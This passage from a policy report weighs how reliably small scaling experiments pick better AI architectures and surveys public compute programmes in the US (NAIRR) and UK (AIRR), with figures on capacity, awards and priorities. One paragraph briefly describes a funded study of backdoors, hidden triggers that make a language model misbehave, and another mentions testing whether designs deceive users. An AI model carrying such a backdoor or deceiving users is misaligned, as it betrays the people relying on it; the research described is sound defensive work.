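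Forethought also argues that growing budgets make such improvements easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale. If so, companies with the most compute will find these designs more easily than academics will, and a public programme has less to add.

The transformer is still a fairly reassuring example for researchers who have to start small. It was already ahead in the smallest comparisons, and the fitted curves cross at only around 10¹³ FLOP, or a fortieth of a second on an H100. A small test would have picked the transformer but underestimated its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that a design could lose at small scale and win at large scale, but the transformer is not an example of this.

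### How a small test can pick the wrong design

An invented example shows what it would cost to find one. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but its gain grows as a power k of compute:

f(C) = 0.5 × (C / 10¹⁹)^k

The design catches up when f(C) = 1, which happens once compute has grown by a factor of 2^(1/k). For k = 0.1, this factor is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. For k = 0.05, it is 2²⁰, or about a million.

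| | k = 0.1 | k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Compute at which the design draws level | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The same in GPU-hours | about 7,000 | about 7 million |
| Gain at 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 | 1.3 |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, one version needs 1.6 times the transformer's compute and the other needs 1.8 times, so most groups would drop both. Yet the first would cut the compute needed to train a model the size of GPT-6 Astra by more than two-thirds, and a 10,000 GPU-hour award would cover a run large enough for it to match the transformer. The second would save about a fifth, but seeing it overtake the transformer would require a run ten times as large as the biggest in the earlier table.

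A bad design can also do well in small tests. A design with a gain of 1.5 over the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP that shrinks as compute^(−0.05) would still be slightly ahead at 10²² FLOP, but would fall behind at about 3 × 10²². At 10²⁷ FLOP it would need 1.7 times as much compute as the transformer. Forethought mentions a possible real case involving data rather than architecture. According to one paper, filtering out poor training text helps at small budgets, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

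Small experiments have already misled researchers about how to scale transformers. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the rule gave too little to data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive the first rule. They calculate that the two rules perform similarly at the scales of the original experiments, but that the newer one has a gain of 3.7 over the older one at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

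There is less evidence that the ranking of architectures changes with scale. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a 2023 comparison of ten language-model architectures, with matched training and evaluation, in which it did. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes how the developers of the Ring-linear models chose a mixture of standard attention layers and linear ones, which need less compute. Such mixtures outperformed the pure transformer throughout, and one with seven linear layers for every standard layer did well at high compute budgets. The developers used that ratio in their larger model and four to one in the smaller.

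Merrill and colleagues project that, to reach the same loss, their purely recurrent network would need about 1.2 times as much data as the transformer at 1 billion parameters, but that the transformer would need about 1.7 times as much at 70 billion. However, the largest model behind this projection had about a billion parameters, and the differences between the fitted exponents were within the statistical uncertainty, so training larger models could show that there is no crossover.

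### What extrapolation can repair

Researchers can reduce these risks by measuring how the gap between the two designs changes with compute, as well as the gap itself. They train both designs at several levels of compute, tune each one separately and fit a curve to the losses. They then predict the loss of a larger model and train that model to check the prediction.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, did this for a transformer that grows during training. Partway through, the training program copies the middle layers and trains the copies separately, which makes the model deeper. The gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.55 at 10²⁰, which corresponds to a k of about 0.04. The group then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version with eight times the largest compute in their fits,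 and its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted.

That final run took about 850 GPU-hours, which a modest academic award could cover. Chen and colleagues also project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is much less certain because it assumes 8,000 times the compute of their largest run.

A single training run can supply several of these measurements. Merrill and colleagues trained seven sizes of each architecture, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Five times during each run, they lowered the learning rate to zero and recorded the loss, as though training had ended there. By the formulas given earlier, the seven runs took roughly 1,400 GPU-hours per architecture, a small fraction of the compute used to train their 7-billion-parameter hybrid.

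Wang and colleagues predicted the losses of models trained with up to ten times the largest compute in their fits, and every prediction was within 0.5%. A 0.5% error in loss corresponds to about a 12% difference in compute, judging by two of these runs, in which 2.2 times as much compute lowered the loss from 2.63 to 2.54. With errors of that size, a group could detect an architecture that made training 1.5 times as compute-efficient, but it could easily miss one that made it 1.1 times as efficient.

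Longer projections quickly become too imprecise to distinguish between good designs. Merrill and colleagues predicted a loss of 2.05 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but it was 2.02. The 0.03 error is as large as the difference between the hybrid and the transformer at 7 billion parameters. For models trained with 10²² FLOP, they project that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

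The main problem is estimating the slope of the curve, k. If a group misjudges k by 0.05, its estimate of the gain will be off by 12% after a tenfold increase in compute. Between 10²⁰ and 10²⁷ FLOP the error grows to a factor of 2.2, which is enough to change which architecture appears better. A run at 10²² or 10²³ FLOP is therefore worth paying for even when the small runs fit a curve closely.

Poor tuning can also make the curve misleading. Chen and colleagues also tested a simpler change to the transformer, which normalises the signal between groups of layers and adds back an earlier part of it. This version had a better exponent than the standard transformer when it used its own settings, but the improvement disappeared when it used the standard transformer's settings.

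A curve also applies only to the conditions of the test. Beck and colleagues found that longer texts sharply reduced the best transformer size for a given amount of compute, while the best xLSTM size changed little. Chen and colleagues tested models that pass the text through the same layers several times, and found that the best number of passes depended on the data. With fresh text, one or two passes were best at every level of compute. With 100 million tokens repeated ten times, the best number of passes rose from about one to about seven as compute increased. Companies may run short of fresh text, so researchers who test with plentiful data could reject a design that companies will later need.

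Reinforcement learning results are even harder to predict from small models. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works badly, or not at all, below a certain scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it. To test how a new architecture responds to reinforcement learning, a group must first pretrain a fairly capable model, and it needs an equally capable transformer for comparison. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough for one pretraining run at 10²² FLOP, but not two.

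## The United States: the National AI Research Resource

American researchers who need more computing power than their university owns can apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, runs it as a matching service. Researchers apply in one place, and because NAIRR owns no supercomputer, successful applicants get time on machines that government agencies, universities and companies already have.

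### From task force to lasting programme

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 told NSF and the White House science office to form a task force to study whether a national AI research resource was feasible and how to run it. According to NSF, the task force had 12 experts, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, and began work in June 2021. *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that in early 2023 the task force recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion over six years.

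The task force argued that unequal access to computing power constrains "the breadth of ideas incorporated into AI innovations", which is close to the case for testing neglected designs. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University quotes the passage in its study of the pilot.

Congress has not funded anything on that scale. Instead, an executive order of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 using existing agency funds and donations from companies. At a congressional hearing the next month, NSF's Tess deBlanc-Knowles said the pilot would initially prioritise "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", along with uses of AI in health, the environment and infrastructure.

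The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended turning it into a lasting program. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had by then served about 900 research teams and educators. NSF counts more than 800 research projects, and classroom projects may account for the difference.

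The programme's long-term funding is far from secure. When NSF invited bids for the operations centre in 2025, Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. Senate bill S. 4441, listed by CongressDocket, would establish it in law. For fiscal 2026, a House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting NSF's whole budget by 54%, including programmes that support AI, according to AAU, the association of leading American research universities. Congress can ignore such requests, but a university can't rely on it to do so when planning a three-year study of a new architecture.

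### Who pays for the chips

The $35 million comes to $7 million a year, and it pays for staff, a web portal, training and user support. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the centre from using the award to buy or run the machines that researchers compute on. Support staff are still worth having because, as Khandelwal and colleagues found, untuned code can waste most of a chip's speed. But the pilot took on about 360 teams a year. At that rate, the centre would have less than $20,000 per team even if it spent the whole award on helping them.

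Most of the machines belong to university computing centres, which run them on separate NSF grants. *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026) reports that the NSF office that makes these grants spent $249 million in fiscal 2025, but that sum also covered networks, software, data systems and training. The grants run out at different times. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, for example, reports that it received two extra grants totalling $4 million to keep its Bridges-2 machine running until September 2027.

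The largest investment by far is a new national facility in Texas, which costs about $457 million (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). NSF pays for it from a separate construction account. The facility will serve every field of science and engineering, and NAIRR will be one of its many users.

Companies have donated the rest. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on its cloud, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Voltage Park, a cloud company, promised one million H100 GPU-hours, according to NSF. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, Nvidia's cloud time would equal eight million GPU-hours, or fewer if Nvidia valued it at a higher list price.

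Donations can also stop. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds were all "on pause" by January 2026. Some donations are also useless for testing a new architecture. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts, but the credits only buy access to its finished models, so researchers can use them to study how a transformer behaves but not to train a different architecture.

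In August 2026 NSF announced another $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which are partnerships of universities, state and local governments, companies and philanthropists. NSF says the hubs will give researchers and students in their region access to computing power and train technical staff. According to *NSF 26-513 Opens a Second AI Hub Competition* (2026), a summary by the grant-writing company Granted, NSF plans about ten awards, with no more than one per state, and the money is for people, not GPUs. Proposals were due on 4 November. If Granted is right, each hub will get around $10 million and will have to get its chips elsewhere, probably from its state or from companies.

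### How a researcher gets an allocation

Dahan and colleagues describe the process for a full research award:

1. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages, covering the goal, the computing power needed, the help needed and the team. The estimate of computing power has to show its working: how long one training run takes, how many runs the project needs, and where those numbers come from.
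2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal in a round held about once a month. They consider how well it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible and whether the team has relevant experience.
3. A committee with a representative of every computing provider matches approved proposals to machines. It can choose a different machine from the one requested, or change the number of hours.
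4. The researcher hears the result within three months and gets access one to three weeks later.
5. The team has 12 months to use the hours. It must report on its progress and make its results openly available.

The pilot's first call limited awards to six months, according to the *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Researchers can now hold several awards at once or apply to extend one.

Start-up awards are quicker. The researcher fills in a form, can add one page of explanation, and gets an answer within two weeks. The award covers a capped number of hours on one machine for up to three months. A group can use it to find out how fast its code runs before asking for a full allocation. This is especially useful for an unfamiliar architecture, since nobody has published timings for it.

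A full award may come less than four months after an application, which is soon enough for a doctoral student. But the award includes no money, and according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants need existing funding for the research itself. An independent safety researcher at an American nonprofit can apply, but must already have a salary. A group without funding would have to win a grant from one set of reviewers and computing time from another.

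Some of the review criteria also make it harder to test unusual designs. Reviewers look for "potential for near-term progress", and Dahan and colleagues list a lack of experience at a similar scale among the common weaknesses of proposals. Checking for experience is a sensible way to avoid wasting computing hours, but a group that has only trained models with 500 million parameters may struggle to get enough hours to train one with seven billion. Its best route is probably a series of gradually larger awards, each requiring a new application.

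The matching committee includes companies, so a researcher working on a rival to the transformer might hesitate to submit a detailed plan. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from the companies. NAIRR still publishes the abstracts of successful proposals. It also requires final reports, which could help because companies rarely disclose the designs they tried and dropped.

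### How much computing power NAIRR has

CSET estimated the pilot's size from the six federal computing resources available in April 2024. It looked up the chips' peak speeds in the number format commonly used for AI training and added them up. The total was 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which CSET equated to about 5,000 H100s. This report counts one H100 as 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives about 3,800.

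Most of those machines were also used for other science, so in August 2024 CSET made a second estimate, of the computing power promised to AI projects. It multiplied each machine's speed by the hours set aside for those projects. The hours totaled 3.3 million, some counted per GPU and some per node (one computer in a larger machine, often with several GPUs). The compute totaled 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding 750,000 hours not assigned to a specific machine.

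CSET assumed that the chips would run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the total falls to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 900,000 H100 GPU-hours. A single run at 10²⁴ FLOP, the last size in the previous section's table, takes 700,000 GPU-hours. All the projects together therefore had little more than enough for one such run.

The estimate also went out of date almost immediately. Summit, an Energy Department supercomputer in Tennessee, supplied 87.5% of the estimated capacity. The department had kept it running past its planned retirement at the end of 2023 and was due to shut it down in October 2024. The department awards time on Frontier, a newer and much faster machine, through separate programmes. Without Summit, the systems on CSET's original list have a combined speed equivalent to about 470 H100s.

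NAIRR has since added newer machines. The table uses the chip counts that Dahan and colleagues gave in January 2026 and shows how long each machine would take if it did nothing else.

| Machine | H100-class chips | 10,000 GPU-hours | 160,000 GPU-hours | 700,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista, Texas | 608 | 16 hours | 11 days | 48 days |
| DeltaAI, Illinois | 456 | 22 hours | 15 days | 64 days |
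| Expanse AI, San Diego | 136 | 3 days | 7 weeks | 7 months |
| Bridges-2, Pittsburgh | 80 | 5 days | 12 weeks | 1 year |
| Anvil AI, Purdue | 80 | 5 days | 12 weeks | 1 year |

The middle figure, 160,000 GPU-hours, is roughly what Merrill and colleagues needed for their 7-billion-parameter hybrid. A centre would need a very good reason to give one project its whole machine for two weeks.

These five machines have 1,360 H100-class chips. More than 2,000 older GPUs on the same list add the equivalent of roughly 400 more, for a total of about 1,800. That total is nearly four times the pilot's 2024 capacity without Summit and about half its capacity with Summit. It is about a thousandth of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

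The chips are spread over several sites, so no project can train one model on all of them. Researchers can't use any of the five machines to test whether a design trains reliably on a thousand H100s, which is one of the things a company would want to know before adopting it.

Apon describes a first stage of the new Texas facility with 2,000 two-socket nodes of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Early users were due to start in March 2026, with full operation due in early 2027. If every socket holds one Blackwell, and a Blackwell does the work of a little over two H100s, the machine will equal about 9,000 H100s, or five times the rest of the list. NAIRR users' share will depend on how NSF divides the machine among the sciences. Even the whole machine would need about nine years for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

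NAIRR also offers some hardware that isn't built around GPUs. San Diego's Voyager has 42 nodes with eight Intel Gaudi chips each, Pittsburgh has two machines from the chipmaker Cerebras, and Argonne National Laboratory has a testbed with four kinds of AI chip. A design that lost Hooker's hardware lottery because it suits GPUs poorly might run better on one of these. But these systems are small, and at least one of Argonne's four kinds of chip, made by Groq, is for running trained models, not training them.

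### How large the awards are

NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, although the matching committee can offer less. Sample requests in a training session show roughly what experienced applicants ask for. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) rate as "excellent" a request for 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue and 25,000 hours on the Intel chips in San Diego, for about 200 training runs. Half of the request was for work on more efficient transformers, so reviewers evidently do not object to architecture research as such.

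The applicants based their estimate on A100s and reported that an H100 was twice as fast, so the Purdue part of the request equals 25,000 H100 GPU-hours. The full search for an unfamiliar design in Wang and colleagues' protocol takes up to 9,600 H100 GPU-hours. An award of this size would therefore cover the search and two runs at 10²² FLOP, one for the new design and one for its matched baseline.

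Another sample request was for 18,000 node-hours on machines with four A100s per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. Michael and Middelkoop criticise it because the earlier experiments it describes, of 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours each, don't add up to that total.

The average award is probably smaller. The equivalent of 1,800 H100s running all year would provide about 16 million GPU-hours, but the machines also serve other programmes. If NAIRR received a fifth of those hours, a share assumed here for illustration, each of its 360 new teams a year would get about 9,000 GPU-hours, close to the 10,000 in the worked example. Many teams, such as those analysing medical images, need far less, which leaves more for the others.

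Companies and the Energy Department have provided the largest awards. Antypas reports that by the end of March 2025, 266 projects had used government resources and 172 had used company resources, with some using both. Summit was due to retire in 2024 and three company clouds are paused, so NAIRR now has fewer places to run very large projects, at least until the Texas machine is fully open.

Researchers want much more computing power than NAIRR can provide. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a nonprofit that supplies privacy software to the pilot, mentions requests totaling 100 million GPU-hours. That is more than six times what all the listed GPUs could provide in a year of continuous work, though a few enormous requests may account for much of it. The figure measures what researchers requested rather than what they received, although OpenMined took it as a sign that compute is available. Antypas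 counted more than 600 requests by April 2025, of which NSF had approved 350.

### What the projects study

NSF tracks how NAIRR's compute is divided among the sciences, but this breakdown doesn't show how much goes to new AI designs. An award in computer science or biology could support either a new kind of network or a better chatbot. Descriptions of individual projects are more informative.

Apon, Antypas and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* together describe 13 research projects, not counting classroom projects and demonstrations of secure data handling. Seven apply AI to medicine, farming or the environment. For example, one team is building a model of all the water on and under American land, and another is planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Four study the security, robustness or inner workings of AI models, including the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for examining large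 models from the inside. Of the other two, one detects faked audio and video, and the other tests whether AI systems can untie knots.

None of the 13 is developing a new general-purpose architecture, but one comes close to the question of which designs are safer. In "Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective", a University of Washington group studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The group found that how easily developers can repair a model depends partly on what they first trained it to do. This safety comparison between training methods needed no new architecture.

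If these 13 projects were typical, about 250 of NAIRR's 800 would concern security, robustness or interpretability, and fewer would concern alignment in the narrow sense of getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Probably fewer than 160, a fifth of the total, would work on new architectures, because 13 random picks would miss a group that large only about one time in 18. But the sample isn't random, because NSF picked these projects to show the public and other researchers what NAIRR is good for, and a tool that spots crop pests is easier to explain than a change to a neural network. Some NAIRR projects therefore probably do work on new architectures, but nothing in NSF's account of the programme suggests that they are a large part of it.

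Safety has also become less prominent in the official priorities. SDSC (2024) reports that the first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on language model safety and security. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) gives a list of focus areas from the same month, which included research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". By September 2025, the list no longer included the word "safety", and the nearest item was AI methods that "enable scientific discovery and improve AI interpretability, security and trust".

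An alignment project could still qualify under that heading, and a new architecture could qualify as an open-source model or method. But neither list includes new architectures, let alone tests of which ones are easier to align. A group proposing such a test has to present it as work on one of the listed priorities and compete with hundreds of projects that fit them more obviously.

### Many small awards or a few large ones

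NAIRR's managers have good reasons to spread the compute widely. When a congressman asked in February 2024 how Congress should judge the pilot, deBlanc-Knowles pointed to the number of underserved researchers it reached and the variety of their projects. By that standard, a hundred modest awards look better than one large award, even if the large one would answer a question that the smaller ones can't.

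Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued at the same hearing for reserving part of NAIRR for "a small number of big-ticket projects each year", chosen by a consortium. Otherwise, he said, researchers would keep reaching the limits of their allocations. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed, pointing to a consortium that had matched urgent COVID-19 research to supercomputers. Clark's company had an interest in how the government supports AI research, but NSF drew a similar lesson from the pilot's first year, and Antypas notes that the largest projects may need consortia.

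Outside NAIRR's ordinary awards, NSF is already giving $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a single project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, according to NSF. The combined sum is more than four times the operations centre's five-year budget. The institute's researchers also led the comparison of the Olmo hybrid with a transformer, so they have the skills to test architectures at scale, although the money isn't for that.

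Voltage Park's million GPU-hours could cover a hundred awards of 10,000 GPU-hours, each enough for one run at 10²² FLOP, or a single run at 10²⁴ FLOP, with 300,000 GPU-hours left for the smaller experiments that should come before it. A consortium would have to be fairly confident in a design before choosing the single run, and it could get that confidence only from earlier tests of the kind the small awards would support.

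## The United Kingdom and Europe: national supercomputers and their calls

The United Kingdom offers much larger awards than NAIRR usually makes. In the summer of 2026 its AI Research Resource (AIRR) invited proposals for up to 1.4 million GPU-hours each, enough to train a new architecture and its matched baseline with 10²⁴ FLOP apiece. AIRR can offer this much because the government bought a large machine specifically for AI and decides who uses it. Over the same period, though, AIRR's large calls have shifted from research on AI itself towards the use of AI in other sciences.

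### One large machine and its companions

Most of AIRR's capacity is in Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer that opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the government's overview, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each chip combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU, so a GPU-hour on Isambard-AI is close to an H100 GPU-hour. The machine has about three times the combined capacity of the NAIRR machines available in January 2026, all in one place. A group could therefore test whether a new design trains reliably on a thousand chips, which none of those NAIRR machines allows.

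Isambard-AI's full capacity for a month is 3.9 million GPU-hours, or about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take nearly 15 years. Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, notes that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through a single agreement, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

AIRR opened with a second, smaller machine, Dawn at the University of Cambridge, which had 1,024 Intel chips. In April, the minister Narayan (2026) confirmed in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, that neither machine had gained any chips since the launch. Zenith, a Cambridge machine built with the chipmaker AMD, has since replaced Dawn. It cost £36 million and has roughly six times Dawn's performance, according to *UK Sovereign AI* by Hazell (2026), who works at Bristol's supercomputing centre.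 If each of Dawn's chips did half the work of an H100, Zenith would equal about 3,000 H100s, and AIRR would be about 40% larger than when it opened.

The government wants AIRR to be at least 20 times larger by 2030. Counting from Isambard-AI alone, that means the equivalent of about 109,000 H100s, or 6% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 3,000-fold in five years, so AIRR will fall further behind even if it meets its target. But a test of a given size doesn't need more compute when companies train bigger models. A month on 109,000 H100s would supply about 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than any architecture comparison described so far has used.

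Much of the growth depends on a new £750 million machine. *Expression of Interest* (2026), the UK science and technology department's (DSIT's) search for a site, gives early 2028 as the date for the first part and the 2029/30 financial year for the full service. At Isambard-AI's cost per chip, £750 million would buy about 18,000 chips. If no other new machine contributed, each chip would need the computing power of five or six H100s for AIRR to reach its target.

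Newer chips may make that possible, but DSIT has set aside £400 million of the money for hardware specialised for inference, which means running models that are already trained. The remaining £350 million has to cover conventional chips, the data centre and its infrastructure. Total capacity could therefore grow twentyfold while training capacity grows much less.

Inference hardware would still be useful for safety research. Researchers could use it to run a finished model through thousands of test situations, or to generate the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs. But somebody has to train the model first, and a chip that runs transformers very efficiently may run an unfamiliar architecture badly. In that case the government would be adding to the transformer's advantage in Hooker's hardware lottery. An advance market commitment, a promise to buy new chips if suppliers can deliver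 them, makes up £150 million of the £400 million. The government could use this commitment to favour chips that handle more than one kind of network. DSIT wants to "expand access to novel architectures", though it seems to mean computer hardware, not neural networks.

### Access routes and what each one could pay for

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles most applications. The main routes since the launch have been:

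| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours | FLOP | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers and companies | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10²² | 3 months |
| Innovator, closed January 2026 | Larger teams from universities and industry | 50,000–150,000 | 7 × 10²² to 2.2 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| AI for Science call, closed December 2025 | Universities, charities, companies | 200,000–1,000,000 | 2.9 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
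| Open access call, closed July 2026 | Universities, companies, public bodies | 50,000–1,400,000 | 7 × 10²² to 2 × 10²⁴ | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government's venture fund backs | up to 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | varies |

Gateway suits the early stages of testing an architecture. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* lists testing novel algorithms among Gateway's purposes. A staff member gives each application a light review, decisions come every two weeks, and successful applicants should have access about a month after applying. Spread evenly over three months, 10,000 GPU-hours would keep fewer than five chips running, hardly more than the four a typical academic had in 2024. But the Gateway chips are newer, and a group can instead use a hundred of them for four days. The award would cover either Wang and colleagues' full search for an unfamiliar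 design or one run at 10²² FLOP, but not both.

A group that has used over 90% of its hours can ask for another 50%. It can also apply again, though each application has to stand on its own and newcomers get priority. After that, an academic group has to wait for a call with a minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours. The three calls for larger academic projects closed in December 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. NAIRR reviews full proposals about once a month, so a doctoral student whose first results arrive between calls may do better in the United States.

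Small firms have more choice. The *Cloud access call* (2026) offered them up to £400,000 each for commercial cloud services, although applications were open for only a week. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, £400,000 would buy nearly 180,000 GPU-hours. Sovereign AI, the government's £500 million venture fund, offers the companies it backs up to a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

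Hazell reports that one early recipient is Ineffable Intelligence. Its founder, the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human text, which would be a different paradigm in the sense used here. The company received public support through an investment fund, not a research call.

The *AI open access call* (2026) made the largest offer, 1.4 million GPU-hours, which is enough to repeat the training of Merrill and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter hybrid eight times. Two runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would leave no compute for finding good settings. A more sensible plan would probably be two runs at half that compute, leaving half the award for smaller experiments and failed runs.

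Using a thousand chips at once could be difficult. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours over 12 months averages 160 chips, and a thousand chips would use it up in 58 days. The *AI open access call* imposes usage quotas so that every project gets predictable access, and officials can pause a project to make way for urgent national work. A team can restart a paused training run from a saved copy, but a team that needs a thousand chips should settle the schedule before it starts.

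The call offered 8 million GPU-hours, about two months of Isambard-AI's time, which was enough for five awards of the largest size or 160 of the smallest. Like NAIRR, UKRI therefore had to choose between many small projects and a few large ones, but it had about nine times the compute that CSET estimated for all the AI projects in NAIRR's 2024 pilot.

### From "new paradigms" to AI for science

In January 2025, before the full AIRR machine was ready, UKRI looked for early users. Its *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute* (2025) gave three examples of suitable projects. One was to explore "new paradigms in basic AI research", such as AI safety and novel architectures. This is very close to the proposal that public compute should widen the range of AI designs.

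The first call after that was narrower but still favourable. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) put fundamental AI research first among four priorities, "especially embodied AI", meaning AI that acts through a body such as a robot. The others were biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. Only universities and public research organisations could apply, and they had one week. They also had to have used GPUs for frontier AI research before and to show that they were held back by a lack of computing power, not expertise. Few groups outside the established AI laboratories could have met those conditions in a week.

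By November, fundamental AI research was no longer on the list. The *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) invited proposals on materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technologies. It also included "AI-driven research and scientific discovery", defined as developing new AI models and virtual systems that will enable automated and autonomous science.

An architecture project could qualify under that definition if it produced a model for scientific work. A group with a new general-purpose language architecture would have to argue that automated science needs it, perhaps because the design handles very long records of experiments. Alignment research is harder to fit, because finding out which of two designs is more likely to deceive its users does not itself automate any science. Applicants could reasonably reply that no laboratory should hand its experiments to an AI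 system it can't trust, but they would have to make that argument themselves. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI would have fitted unusually well, since it is meant both to speed up science and to be safer than an agent.

The 2026 call was more open to architecture research. It kept the same scientific priorities, but its description of AI for scientific discovery included "development of novel algorithms and software tools". Research organisations could also apply with fundamental research. A university group with a new architecture was therefore clearly eligible. A group with a new method for training or checking a model's behaviour was probably eligible too, although alignment in that sense does not appear in the call.

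Being eligible is not the same as being likely to win. The *AI open access call* scores proposals on four things:

- how well they fit the priorities and how credible their expected results are
- ambition, novelty, or an opportunity that would not exist without AIRR
- earlier use of GPUs and evidence that the research now needs more
- how the team will handle ethical questions

A safer design earns extra credit only if reviewers count it as a credible scientific result or a sign of ambition. A group that lacks the required GPU experience can get it through Gateway.

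The reviewers are other applicants. Each receives up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so they can't improve their chances by marking down a rival. This is a quick way to review many proposals, but in a call dominated by other sciences, experts in fusion or drug discovery may score a proposal to test a new neural network. They may find it hard to tell an important architectural idea from a small adjustment to the transformer.

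The next step partly makes up for this. Officials sort proposals into three tiers and give computing power to the top tier first, using a partial lottery if there isn't enough for every proposal in it. Proposals in the middle tier may then enter a lottery for whatever remains. An odd idea that two reviewers love and three distrust therefore has a chance if it reaches the middle tier, though it would usually lose under a strict ranking.

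Gateway also uses tiers and a partial lottery. Its examples of suitable algorithms include ones that resist attacks and ones that explain their decisions, both close to safety research. But UKRI also assesses how each project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities.

The change of emphasis follows from what the government wants. On *Node to Node*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast, Emma Hindley, the official in charge of AIRR, said Isambard-AI was built to bring faster scientific breakthroughs and the economic growth that follows from them. A study advising ministers, by the consultancy Technopolis, found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities and concluded that AI is "a cross-disciplinary tool, not a specialist one". A minister who accepts that conclusion will want to spread AIRR's time over more subjects, which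 leaves less for tests of AI itself that need a lot of computing.

### Who used the machine in its first year

In its first year, Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Olson reports that it runs at over 90% of capacity and that academic research gets about three-quarters of its time. At 90%, it supplies about 43 million GPU-hours a year, an average of about 43,000 per project. That is nearly five times the rough estimate of 9,000 for a NAIRR team. But allocations vary widely, since most users of the smaller routes could get only 10,000 or 20,000 GPU-hours.

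The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports how many GPU-hours some of the larger projects used. A team that trained more than 600 models to forecast financial data used 50,000, and one that taught AI to interpret video of everyday activities used 180,000. A project to build language models for Welsh, Gaelic and other British languages used over 500,000. A serious architecture study would need similar amounts, so AIRR can clearly support one if the people who allocate its computing time choose to.

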